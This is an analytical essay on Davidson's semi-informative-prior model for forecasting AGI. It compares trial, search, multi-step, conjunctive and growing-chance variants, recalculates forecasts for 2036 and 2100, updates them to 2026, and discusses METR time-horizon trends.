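The hazard rises until year *m*, the length of the shortest search the forecaster thought possible at the start, and then falls. Before year *m*, each failure raises the hazard because it leaves one fewer candidate to try and doesn't rule out any length she thought possible. After year *m*, each failure also rules out the shortest remaining length, so she expects a longer search. This lowers the hazard by more than using up a candidate raises it. Year *m* is therefore the turning point in the online discussion.

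The trial model's hazard approaches *v*/*t* after many failures, so the two models agree in the long run if *v* = *a*. For the forgetful researchers, *p* is 1/*M*. If the density of *M* is proportional to *M*^(−1 − *a*), the density of *p* is therefore proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1). The beta distribution is proportional to *p*^(*v* − 1) near zero, so *v* and *a* describe the same belief about how likely the problem is to be extremely hard. Remembering past attempts cuts the average search through a given list from *M* years to half that, but a hazard of *a*/*t* stays the same when every waiting time is halved.

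The table compares a search with *a* = 1 and *m* = 100 to the trial model with *N* = 100 and one virtual success.

| Years of failure | Search hazard | Trial hazard | Search survival probability | Trial survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/200 | 1/100 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 1/136 | 1/164 | 68% | 61% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/200 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,100 | 5% | 9% |

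The search's hazard is half the trial model's at the start and twice the trial model's after a century. After a thousand years the hazards differ by only 10%. The survival probabilities never converge, because the early differences in hazard have a permanent effect. In the long run, the trial model gives about twice as high a probability that AGI has not been developed.

For the chance of AGI by 2036, with 64 failures already seen, the search gives 16/136, or 12%, and the trial model gives 8.9%.

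### How much depends on very long lists

A long-run hazard of *a*/*t* requires a heavy tail, so the forecaster must give substantial weight to lists many times longer than the shortest. With *a* = 1 and *m* = 100, for example, she gives a 10% chance to lists of more than a thousand years.

Suppose instead that her belief about *M* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 years. The weight on long lists then falls by the same proportion with every added year. After many failures, nearly all the lists that remain possible are only slightly longer than the time already spent, and the number of years left on them no longer depends on how many have passed. The hazard therefore approaches 1/100. After a thousand years of failure it is about 1/92, compared with 1/1,000 for the heavy-tailed search.

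If a forecaster is certain that *M* is below some maximum, the hazard eventually rises without limit as the number of failures approaches that maximum. The record of failures is identical in all these cases. After a thousand failures, she could consistently expect success within a few years, a century or a millennium, depending on what she believed at the start about the longest lists.

The heavy tail is a reasonable choice for a forecaster who does not know even the order of magnitude of the work required, but a poor one given evidence that the list is short.

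### Seventy years is early

The long-run result is little help in forecasting AGI this century. By 2026 researchers had worked on AI for 70 years, which is short beside *N* = 300. A hazard of 1/*t* would be 1/70, but the trial model with *N* = 300 gives 1/370. The 1/70 figure is right only for someone who thought in 1956 that the list might be no longer than 70 years. If the search had passed the shortest length she thought possible by 2020, then with *a* = 1 her chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 20%, exactly what Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule gives.

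Davidson's central inputs imply a longer search, which is still in its initial period in 2036. In that case, how closely the models agree depends on what the forecaster holds fixed when switching between them. The table compares the trial model with *N* = 300 and one virtual success, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, to the search with *a* = 1 that matches it in one respect.

| What the search has in common with the trial model | Shortest list | AGI by 2036 under the search |
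|---|---|---|
| A 1/300 chance in the first year | 150 years | 6.8% |
| A 25% chance in the first century | 200 years | 4.8% |
| A median wait of 299 years | 299 years | 3.0% |
| The same survival probability in the very long run | 598 years | 1.4% |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because Davidson thinks people can judge the chance of success in a century more easily than the chance in a single year. The hazard in that search rises from 1/400 in 1956 to 1/336 in 2020, while the trial hazard falls from 1/300 to 1/364. The two hazards cross between those years, so the forecasts for 2036 are close. The forecasts for 2100 differ more, at 24% for the search and 18% for the trials.

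The forecast in the last row is a third of the trial model's, although the long-run hazard and chance of failure are the same. Matching long-run behaviour therefore does not imply similar forecasts for 2036. The forecasts are similar when both models start with the same prior for the first century or so.

### Pareto distributions

A waiting time whose hazard is *a*/*t* follows a Pareto distribution. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) justified this distribution by dimensional analysis, by a connection to stable distributions, and by Laplace's rule with an unknown rate of success. The argument from dimensional analysis is easy to reconstruct. If the time already spent is the only quantity a forecaster has, the chance of success in some further period can depend only on the ratio of that period to the time already spent. The Pareto distribution is the only smooth curve with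 this property. A search of unknown length leads to the same curve, but only after year *m*, because until then the forecaster has a second quantity.

Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting the time at which researchers would know how much work remained. In a search, this is when *M* becomes known. After that, a Pareto distribution would be the wrong forecast for AGI itself, because the hazard rises in a search of known length.

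Davidson blurs this distinction by describing their distribution as one over the total time until AGI. Elsewhere he describes their approach correctly and recommends it for events with obvious precursors. For example, anyone can rule out a Mars colony in the near future because the preparations are missing, so it makes more sense to forecast when clear signs that one is coming will appear.

MIRI's notice of the paper quotes its practical conclusion, that a Pareto distribution should lead people to put more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. After 64 years of failure, a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1 implies a median further wait of 64 years, but also a 20% chance of success within the next 16 years. Under a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years, that chance is less than 1%.

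The paper's own forecasts are harder to determine. An AI-generated abstract gives a 13% chance that the event comes within 30 years and a 20% chance that it comes between 40 and 90 years ahead. No Pareto distribution gives both figures. A Pareto distribution's hazard always falls over time, so a 13% chance in the first 30 years leaves at most 17% for the later period. At least one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

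With one virtual success, the trial model is itself a Pareto forecast with *a* = 1, except that the *N* − 1 virtual failures count as time already spent. Davidson's central forecaster therefore makes the same predictions as a Pareto forecaster who believes that people had already spent 299 years failing to build AGI by 1956. Those imaginary years represent her expectation that the problem would be hard. Davidson found the general relationship between the two distributions by simulation and did not prove it. (His formula for the chance that a Pareto wait ends before it doubles, 1 − α/2, should be 1 − 2^(−α), where α is what is here called *a*. The two agree at α = 1.)

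### Davidson's defence without trials

Several readers objected that AI research is not a series of coin tosses. Davidson's longest answer, in Appendix 12 of his report, argues that the forecast can be made without assuming that it is. A forecaster can divide time, research or computing power into chunks and state directly how likely each chunk is to be the one that produces AGI. She then has no *p* to estimate, and can judge the resulting curve by whether its shape looks sensible.

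Davidson admits that, on this view, nothing motivates the choice of a beta-geometric curve. Appendix 12 does not use the idea of a search, which would have given him a motivation. Let *P*(*n*) be the probability, judged from the start, that AGI arrives in year *n*. If *P*(*n*) never rises from one year to the next, a search of unknown length reproduces it exactly. The forecaster only has to give a list of *M* years the weight

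M × [P(M) − P(M + 1)]

A list of *M* years gives each of its years a chance of 1/*M*. The chance of AGI in year *n* is therefore the sum of *P*(*M*) − *P*(*M* + 1) over all lists of *n* years or more. Everything in this sum cancels except *P*(*n*).

Since *P*(*n*) always falls in the trial model, any forecast from that model could also come from a search, given a suitable belief about the length of the list. With *N* = 300 and one virtual success, the equivalent belief is that the list has a median length of about 720 years and a 3% chance of being no longer than 64 years. A forecaster who holds this belief could not use any record of failures to distinguish the two models. The trial model cannot match every search, however, because many searches have a rising hazard.

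Davidson argues that the shape of the curve matters less than three judgements: how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much to learn from failure, and how fast research and computing will grow. He expects that any reasonable curve based on the same judgements would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. The first three rows of the search table fit that expectation. The last row does not, but it reflects a different judgement about difficulty, giving only an 8% chance of AGI in the first century, compared with 25% in the trial model.

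He also offers a more detailed argument, which he calls weak. His framework lets a forecaster choose the curve's starting height and its behaviour in the tail, and make it fall as quickly as she likes, but it cannot keep the curve level. To show that this hardly matters, he compares the trial model with a constant known *p* and with a flat curve, in which every year has the same probability as the first. A search of known length produces a flat curve.

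His table contains an error. He says that all its figures assume no AGI by 2020, but those for the flat curve are 16 times the chance in the first year, which leaves out the effect of the 64 failures. The last column below includes it.

| Chance in the first year | Trial model, v = 1 | Constant known p | Flat curve, as printed | Flat curve, given 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
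| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a flat curve places 64% of its probability before 2020. The next 16 years contain 16 of the remaining 36 percentage points, so the flat curve's forecast for those years is 44%, five times the trial model's. Davidson concluded that a flat curve makes no significant difference for first-trial probabilities below 1/100. That is true at 1/300 and lower, but not near the top of his preferred range.

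Davidson's broader claim still holds after the correction, because the flat curve at 1/100 also changes the judgement about difficulty. It gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving in the first 80 years, whereas the trial model gives 45%. A forecaster who accepts the flat curve is close to assuming a deadline for AGI. The only exception Davidson can think of to the factor of two is a framework that singles out 2020 to 2036, and he sees no grounds on which someone in 1956 could have done so.

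He did not test many other curves. He lists eleven distributions that he thinks his framework cannot approximate and that someone might explore, but says he looked at them only briefly. At least two of them are versions of the trial model rather than real alternatives to it. The Lomax is its continuous-time version, and the Yule–Simon is the case with exactly one virtual failure.

### A search with a known end

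The deadline Davidson takes most seriously is the evolutionary anchor of 10⁴¹ operations. One might suppose that AI developers would probably succeed by the time they had used as much computing as evolution did. The count starts at 10²¹ operations, as in the trial version.

Between those limits he uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold increase in computing the same probability. This is a search of known length with 20 candidates, each an order of magnitude. The choice of scale matters because, if each operation were a candidate instead, a run of 10³⁰ operations would cover only one hundred-billionth of the list.

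Davidson supposes only that AGI is likely to come by 10⁴¹ operations. If "likely" means 80%, each tenfold increase has a 4% chance, judged from the start. GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations had covered about 2.5 of the 20 orders of magnitude by 2020, which used up 10% of the probability. On the cautious path to 2036, the largest run grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI is

(3.3 × 4%)/90% ≈ 15%

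The aggressive path adds 6.3 orders of magnitude and gives a 28% probability of AGI, which matches the figure in Davidson's appendix. An initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible lowers the probability to 22%.

These forecasts are higher than the 13% and 22% from the evolution-based version of the trial model, but that version gave AGI only a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ operations. With the same 50% chance, the log-uniform distribution gives 9% and 17%, which are lower than the trial model's forecasts. Most of the increase therefore comes from assuming a higher chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ operations.

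That confidence is hard to justify precisely. Cotra's estimate for evolution counts only the computation inside nervous systems, not the bodies and surroundings that shaped them, so repeating the process might take a developer far more computation. Davidson warns that an arbitrary end-point makes the probability of each step arbitrary too. Moving the end-point from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵¹ operations while keeping the confidence at 80% lowers the forecast on the cautious path from 15% to about 10%.

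Failures also raise the hazard in this model, whereas they lower it in the trial model. The chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI was 4% at the start and 4.4% after GPT-3. If the informal estimate of 10²⁷ operations for the largest run of 2026 is right, and AGI has not arrived, the chance is now 5.3%. Growth to 10³⁰ operations by 2036 would then give a 16% chance of AGI, compared with 5.8% in the trial model with the five-to-one exchange rate.

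The trial model cannot match the log-uniform distribution even with new inputs. Suppose a forecaster counts each 1% rise in computing from 10²¹ operations as a trial, uses one virtual success, and chooses *N* so that AGI has an 80% chance by 10⁴¹. That range contains about 4,630 trials, so *N* must be about 1,160. The first tenfold increase then has a 17% chance of producing AGI and the last has 0.8%, whereas the log-uniform distribution gives each 4%. The trial model also puts half of the probability below 10²⁶ operations, a level that Grok 4 passed in 2025.

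## What changes when the trials are not exchangeable

In both the trial model and the search of unknown length, the attempts could have been made in any order. The successful candidate might have been the first one tried, and a forecaster in 1956 who treated each year as a coin toss had to regard 1957 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Hardly anyone believes this about AI. A program that falls short of AGI may supply an idea that the next one needs, and a laboratory in 2015 had machines and methods that nobody had in 1957.

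If later work builds on earlier work, the order of the results matters. Suppose AGI requires two steps and researchers can complete at most one a year. They can then succeed in the second year but not in the first. Exchangeability would require "failure, then success" and "success, then failure" to be equally probable. Without it, we can no longer use de Finetti's theorem to represent the forecaster's beliefs as independent trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and the hazard can rise.

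### The light bulb

If the chance of success is constant, the field is in the same position after every failed trial, however much researchers have learned. The reader of Epoch AI's guide who called the approach useless was objecting to this. The reader thought that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of complete success, and later ones have little more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes nearly inevitable.

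The commenter's objection concerns *p* itself, which they expected to rise, whereas the forecaster's estimate of *p* can only fall after each failure.

Another reader defended the constant chance with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for a light bulb. This reader argued that carbonised cotton thread would have worked if Edison had tried it first, and that each failed test left the next one with about the same chance. The commenter replied that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric bulb. Edison's tests came late in nearly a hundred years of work, after Humphry Davy had made a short-lived bulb in the early nineteenth century and about forty years after the first patent.

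The two readers were describing different parts of the same history. Similar tests within one stage may well be exchangeable, but the whole series of attempts from Davy to Edison was not. A count that starts in 1956 is meant to cover the whole series of attempts at AGI, so the commenter's objection applies to it.

According to another reply in the same discussion, Davidson relaxes the assumption in his extensions of the model and finds that doing so makes little difference. Epoch AI also lists the assumption of a constant chance among the framework's weaknesses, and notes that one of the extensions relaxes it.

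Davidson's simplest remedy is a later start date. Someone who thinks the field had no chance in its first ten years can count trials from 1966. With *N* = 300 and one virtual success, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits the remedy is crude, because the chance of success would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in 1966. A model with several steps can produce that gradual rise.

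### Two steps at one unknown rate

The simplest such model has two steps and an exact solution, which Davidson does not give. In continuous time, researchers complete steps at a constant but unknown rate of λ a year, and AGI arrives when they complete the second. The forecaster gives each value of λ a weight proportional to e^(−*b*λ). Her average for λ is then 1/*b*, so a larger *b* means she expects slower progress.

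For a given λ, the chance that no step is complete after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and the chance that exactly one is complete is λ*t* e^(−λ*t*). AGI has not arrived in either case. The survival probability is the average of their sum over her beliefs about λ:

survival probability = b/(b + t) + bt/(b + t)² = b(b + 2t)/(b + t)²

The hazard is the speed at which this falls, divided by the survival probability itself:

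hazard = 2t/[(b + t)(b + 2t)]

With only one step, the same kind of belief gives a survival probability of *b*/(*b* + *t*) and a hazard of 1/(*b* + *t*). This is the continuous-time version of the trial model with one virtual success.

To compare the one-step and two-step models fairly, the forecaster can give both a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, as Davidson's central inputs do. This requires *b* = 300 for one step and *b* = 100 for two. With one step, the survival probability is 300/(300 + *t*).

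| Years of failure | Hazard, one step | Hazard, two steps | Survival probability, one step | Survival probability, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/300 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1/310 | 1/660 | 97% | 99% |
| 33 | 1/333 | 1/335 | 90% | 94% |
| 64 | 1/364 | 1/292 | 82% | 85% |
| 100 | 1/400 | 1/300 | 75% | 75% |
| 200 | 1/500 | 1/375 | 60% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,300 | 1/1,155 | 23% | 17% |

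The two-step hazard starts at zero, passes the one-step hazard after 33 years, and peaks at 1/291 after 71 years. It rises at first because, as the years pass, it becomes more likely that researchers have completed the first step and need only one more. But each year without AGI is also evidence that λ is low, and after the peak this effect is stronger, so the hazard falls. In the long run, both hazards approach 1/*t*.

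For the 16 years after year 64, which correspond to 2021 to 2036, one step gives a 4.2% chance of AGI. Two steps give

1 − 0.802/0.848 ≈ 5.3%

The extra step raises the forecast because both models give a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, but the two-step model puts less of that chance in the early decades. The first 64 years account for 15 percentage points with two steps and 18 with one, so the two-step model has more left for the years that follow. The difference is larger in the forecast for 2100, which is 23% with two steps and 18% with one.

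This version assumes both steps are equally hard. If each step instead has its own unknown rate, so that the speed of the first is no evidence about the speed of the second, the forecast for 2036 rises only to 5.4%.

### Several goals in any order

The parts of a project need not come in a fixed order. Davidson gives the example of a forecast that, by 2036, physicists will have a unified theory, someone will have landed on Mars, and a building will stand more than a kilometre tall. A natural approach is to forecast each separately and multiply the probabilities. AGI may be similar, because its definition covers many abilities. An AI system might drive as well as a person but be unable to teach, or have good vision but plan poorly.

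Davidson's conjunctive model requires researchers to meet several independent goals, in any order. Each goal has its own unknown chance of being met per year, and the forecaster lowers the estimate of that chance as attempts at that goal fail. A goal can be the end of one line of work, such as automating teaching, or a breakthrough that AGI requires. The forecaster does not have to know what the goals are. A model with a single goal is accurate only if all the requirements for AGI are highly correlated, so that researchers who can meet one can soon meet the rest. If even two are roughly independent, he thinks the conjunctive model is better.

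With two goals, the model turns out to give the same forecast as two steps at a shared rate. One goal has a chance of *t*/(*b* + *t*) of being complete after *t* years, so two independent goals have a chance of

[t/(b + t)]²

One minus this is *b*(*b* + 2*t*)/(*b* + *t*)², the survival probability for two steps. The match holds for any number of parts, *k*. When steps share an unknown rate, the chance that exactly *j* are complete after *t* years is [*b*/(*b* + *t*)] × [*t*/(*b* + *t*)]^*j*, and summing over *j* ≥ *k* gives [*t*/(*b* + *t*)]^*k*. So a forecaster who knows only that AGI has not arrived does not have to choose between *k* steps with one common difficulty and *k* goals with separate difficulties.

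Davidson compared models with one, two and a hundred goals, and adjusted the first-trial probability for each goal to keep the chance of AGI in the first century the same. At his central estimate, the first-trial probability is 1/300 for one goal, about 1/100 for each of two, and 1/30 for each of five. The table shows his forecasts for 2036, and the top row gives the first-trial probability in the one-goal model.

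| Number of goals | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| A hundred | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

(The last column looks like a slip, because a hundred goals should give a higher forecast than two. Recalculating it gives 0.7% for two goals and 0.9% for a hundred.)

Going from one goal to a hundred less than doubles the central forecast. Adding more goals barely changes it, because [*t*/(*b* + *t*)]^*k* approaches e^(−*c*/*t*) as *k* grows, with *c* about 139 years if the chance in the first century is 25%. In that limit, the forecast for 2036 is 7.0%. The limit is a Fréchet distribution, one of the eleven curves that Davidson lists for others to explore.

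The forecast rises because each goal must be easy. For researchers to have a 25% chance of meeting all hundred goals in a century, each goal needs about a 42% chance of being met in its first year. After 64 years, only about two goals would still be unmet on average.

Davidson leaves the opposite case, where any one of several routes is enough, for future work. With two independent routes, the chance that neither has succeeded after *t* years is [*b*/(*b* + *t*)]², which is what the continuous-time trial model gives with two virtual successes. If the chance in the first century is again 25%, the forecast for 2036 is 4.4%.

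### Ten steps in a row

In Davidson's sequential model, researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per trial, and each step has its own unknown difficulty. He could not solve this model exactly, so he simulated it. The results resemble those of the conjunctive model, but the hazard stays low for longer and then rises higher.

With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes that of the one-step model after about 50 years, and the two stay within a factor of about two of each other from then on. If the ten steps instead share one unknown rate, the formula above gives a 6.6% chance of AGI by 2036, which is also within a factor of two of 4.2%.

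More steps would keep the hazard low for longer, but Davidson would not accept a model that kept it low for too long. He thinks nobody in 1956 could reasonably have said that AGI needed so many steps that it could not arrive by 2020.

The agreement holds only if the forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the first hundred years regardless of how many steps it needs, and does not know how many steps remain in 2020.

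### If the first century changes too

Davidson holds the 100-year probability fixed. Learning that a task has ten parts is usually a reason to expect it to take longer, but he had already allowed for this in his first-trial probability. The technologies from which he estimated it probably needed several breakthroughs themselves, and he chose a value as low as 1/300 partly because AGI seemed to need unusually many. Lowering the 100-year probability as well would count the same difficulty twice.

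A forecaster who has not allowed for AGI requiring more than one goal should lower her probability of AGI, sometimes by a lot. If AGI requires a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300, her chance of AGI in the first century is 25% and her forecast for 2036 is 4.2%. If it requires two such goals, and they are independent, those figures fall to 6% and 1.4%.

The forecast also depends on the period over which the one-goal and hundred-goal models are made to agree. Davidson says the forecast can be very low if we start from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, assume a hundred goals, and match the chance of AGI over 500 years instead of 100, but he gives no figure. In the one-goal model, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 implies a 33% chance of AGI in 500 years. If the hundred-goal model must give the same 33%, its chance in the first century is 0.5%, and its forecast for 2036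 is 0.1%, compared with 1.5% in the one-goal model.

Davidson thinks confidence in this position would be unreasonable, given what scientific fields have achieved within a century, but he gives it some weight. The calculation shows that the agreement he found depends on forecasters agreeing about the first century. Two people with the same expectations over 500 years can give probabilities of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of fifteen.

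### If the forecaster knows what remains

The two-step forecast of 5.3% averages over two very different situations. Given only that AGI has not arrived after 64 years, there is a 72% chance that researchers have completed neither step and a 28% chance that they have completed one. The table shows the forecast in each situation, with *b* = 100 as before.

| What the forecaster knows in 2020 | AGI by 2036, two steps at one shared rate | AGI by 2036, two goals with separate rates |
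|---|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Neither part is complete | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One part is complete | 17% | 8.9% |

If the two steps share a rate, learning that one is complete, rather than neither, multiplies the forecast by about 21. The completed step leaves less to do and is also evidence that steps are easier than the forecaster feared. If the steps have separate rates, completing one is no evidence of how hard the other is, so the increase is smaller.

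Davidson reports a similar calculation in an appendix. It uses Laplace's first-trial probability of one half for every goal and assumes that each remaining goal has gone unmet for 64 years.

| Independent goals known to remain | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Three unmet goals lower Laplace's 20% to below 1%, even with a starting belief that Davidson considers far too optimistic. The chance by 2120 falls much less, because researchers could meet several hard goals in a century.

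The calculation takes no account of goals already met. If AGI had needed a thousand goals and researchers had met 997 of them, the forecast for the other three would still be 0.8%. Davidson says this shows how strong the assumption of independence is. If the goals were instead steps completed at a shared rate, 997 steps in 64 years would mean more than fifteen a year, and the last three would take about ten weeks. The two forecasts start from the same record of progress and differ only in whether success at one goal counts as evidence about another.

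Davidson suggests that a more plausible way to reach a low forecast is to suppose that several goals remain but that people have been working on them for only about five years. He did not model this, and under Laplace's rule it raises the forecast. After five failures, one goal has a 73% chance of success within the next 16 years, so the chance of achieving three independent goals is 38%. To bring the forecast down to 1%, the first-trial probability would have to be lowered to about 1/54 for each goal.

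The isolated forecaster of 1956 cannot use any of these results, because her bulletins do not report which goals researchers have met, so Davidson leaves the calculation out of his main estimate. Anyone who has followed the field has opinions about what is missing, and those opinions can move the forecast by far more than a factor of two in either direction. One academic who reviewed his report considered the omission a serious gap, noting that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to recalculate the model's inputs after each one.

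### A chance that grows each year

Even a project with only one step can become easier over time. Larger teams and better tools might make a year of work in 2015 more likely to produce AGI than a year in 1960. Davidson accepts that this could raise the annual chance of success, and he accounts for it by defining trials in terms of research effort or computing power.

Suppose instead that the underlying yearly chance rises by 5% every year from an unknown starting level. If the forecaster knows the growth rate, she can restore exchangeability by changing what counts as a trial. The first year holds one trial, the second 1.05, the third about 1.10, and so on. Every trial now has the same unknown chance of success, and the number of trials in the first *t* years is

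(1.05^t − 1)/0.05

This gives 434 trials in the 64 years up to 2020 and another 537 by the end of 2036. To keep a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, which contains 2,610 trials, *N* − 1 must be three times that number, or 7,830. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

537/(7,830 + 434 + 537) ≈ 6.1%

compared with 4.2% for a constant chance.

Over a long run of failures, the growing version's hazard per year rises towards 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, rather than falling towards 1/*t*. This behaviour led Davidson to reject single researcher-years as trials.

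The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, always with a 25% chance in the first century.

| Yearly growth in the chance of success | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Yearly hazard after a very long failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 18% | falls towards zero |
| 2% | 5.9% | 39% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 73% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 96% | 9.1% |

The forecasts for 2036 support Davidson's claim that another reasonable curve would change his answer by less than a factor of two. He made that claim only about 2036, and it fails for 2100, where growth of 5% a year multiplies the forecast by four. Fixing the chance for the century up to 2056 limits how much a forecast for 2036 can vary, but has very little effect on one for several decades later.

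At 10% growth, the forecast for 2036 is lower than with no growth, because the later years of the first century contain so many trials that most of the 25% probability falls after 2036.

Steady growth in the annual chance of success also comes close to imposing a deadline. At 5% growth a year, the forecaster must give AGI a 79% chance of arriving within 150 years of the start, compared with 33% if the annual chance is constant. She needs a reason to expect the chance to grow and to keep growing. An expanding workforce would be a reason for as long as it kept expanding, but the easiest ideas may also run out, which would make later years less productive.

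If a forecaster does not know the growth rate, no single definition of a trial makes the results exchangeable. Trials shortened to allow for 5% growth have equal chances of success if growth is 5%, but if there is no growth, the later trials are less likely to succeed because they are shorter. She could still choose trial lengths that made her forecast fit the trial formula, but those lengths would depend on her beliefs about growth and would not measure time, research or computing.

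Suppose she gives equal weight to no growth and to 5% growth. Both versions still give a 25% chance of AGI in the first century. The 64 failures up to 2020 were slightly more likely under growth, because that version puts very little probability on the early years, so its weight rises from 50% to 53%. Her forecast for 2036 is 5.2%. If AGI still does not arrive, her yearly chance climbs to about 1/83 after 130 years of failure. It then drops to 1/279 after 200 years, because AGI would almost certainly have arrived by then under growth, and that version has lost nearly all its weight.

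The chance of success can also change abruptly or fall. The reviewer who wanted more attention to breakthroughs mentioned a government hostile to AI research and a country that attacks a rival to stop it from building AGI first. A forecaster could add a version of the model for each such event, but she couldn't use the count of failures to choose its weight, because the event may never have happened before.

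## How the model stands against the evidence of 2026

Davidson's count stops at the end of 2020. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the number of failed years rises from 64 to 70, and a forecaster with *N* = 300 and one virtual success gives the next year a chance of 1/370. Davidson did not publish a forecast from this date, but his formula gives her chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036:

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

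That is down from 4.2% for the sixteen years from 2021. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 5.6%, and 1/1000 gives 0.9%. If she counts trials by research effort, and the field has kept growing at 11% a year, she gets 5.0%. With yearly trials, her median date has moved from 2383 to 2395.

The probability fell almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The same forecaster put the chance of AGI within ten years at 2.68% at the end of 2020, and puts it at 2.64% at the end of 2026.

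Davidson's overall estimate fell further. For readers who felt sure in 2021, from the state of AI at the time, that AGI was at least five years away, he assumed that it would not arrive by the end of 2025. This lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Unless AGI has already arrived, as some people now claim, that assumption was correct. The two figures imply that his mixture of versions gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025, or 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with 0.4 a year for the next eleven years. Rapid early growth in spending on computing would produce this pattern.

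### A year of progress counts as a failure

Between 2020 and 2026 the leading AI systems went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, but the model's forecast went down. The isolated forecaster's bulletins do not report what AI systems can do, so she counts a year of enormous improvement as a failure, just as she would a year of no improvement.

If trials are counted by research effort, a year in which total research grows by 11% holds 10.5 trials, and one in which it grows by 21% holds 19. Faster growth therefore raises the forecast chance of AGI before the year begins, but if the year ends without AGI, the extra trials only add to the count of failures.

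Lowering the estimated chance of success after each failed trial is the right way to update for someone who knows only that AGI has not yet arrived. Someone waiting for a parcel should likewise lose a little hope each day it doesn't come, unless she can track the van and see it getting closer, in which case her hope should grow. How much the model is worth in 2026 therefore depends on whether anyone can tell how close AGI is.

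Davidson's forecaster may not use the achievements or methods of AI research, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, AI researchers' opinions, or theorems from computer science. Davidson excluded even the mild claim in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off.

He did sketch how a reader might take such evidence into account. In 2021 he named being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research as tasks at which AI was not close to human performance. He thought this should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, and that how much depends on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and the reader's confidence in judging them. He thought expert surveys and Cotra's work on computing requirements should raise the probability, and economic history could move it either way. Income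 per person in the United States has grown at a very even rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that a technology will soon make growth much faster. However, several models of world output over much longer periods predict an acceleration this century.

The evidence on his list of tasks is mixed. In late November 2026, *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the researcher Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about the zeros of a function. Anthropic had already cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same issue described AI systems as remarkably bad at writing.

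### When the model is worth using

Davidson distinguishes cases where his framework applies from cases where it is useful. It applies when a forecaster is deeply uncertain how hard something is and has no evidence pointing to a particular date or deadline. He thinks it could apply to a socialist revolution in the United States, but not to the next British general election, which has a legal deadline.

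Even where the framework applies, it is useless if the evidence it leaves out is good enough. For example, nobody needs a prior for the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date. Davidson says one common reason for not needing the framework is that people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and extrapolate from the rate of progress between years. His example is the number of transistors on a chip. Someone predicting when it will pass some threshold should extend the trend and ignore the years in which it had not yet done so.

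The transistor forecast needs a countable unit of progress and a threshold in the same unit. AI research in 2026 has several candidates for the unit.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which the system succeeds half the time. The tasks are largely in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January figures give a doubling time of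 89 days for the period since 2024.

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would need about seven more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. It would get there near the end of 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in spring 2030 at seven months per doubling. But METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is uncertain. A system that finishes a year-long software project half the time might also be unable to do other kinds of work, such as teaching a class.

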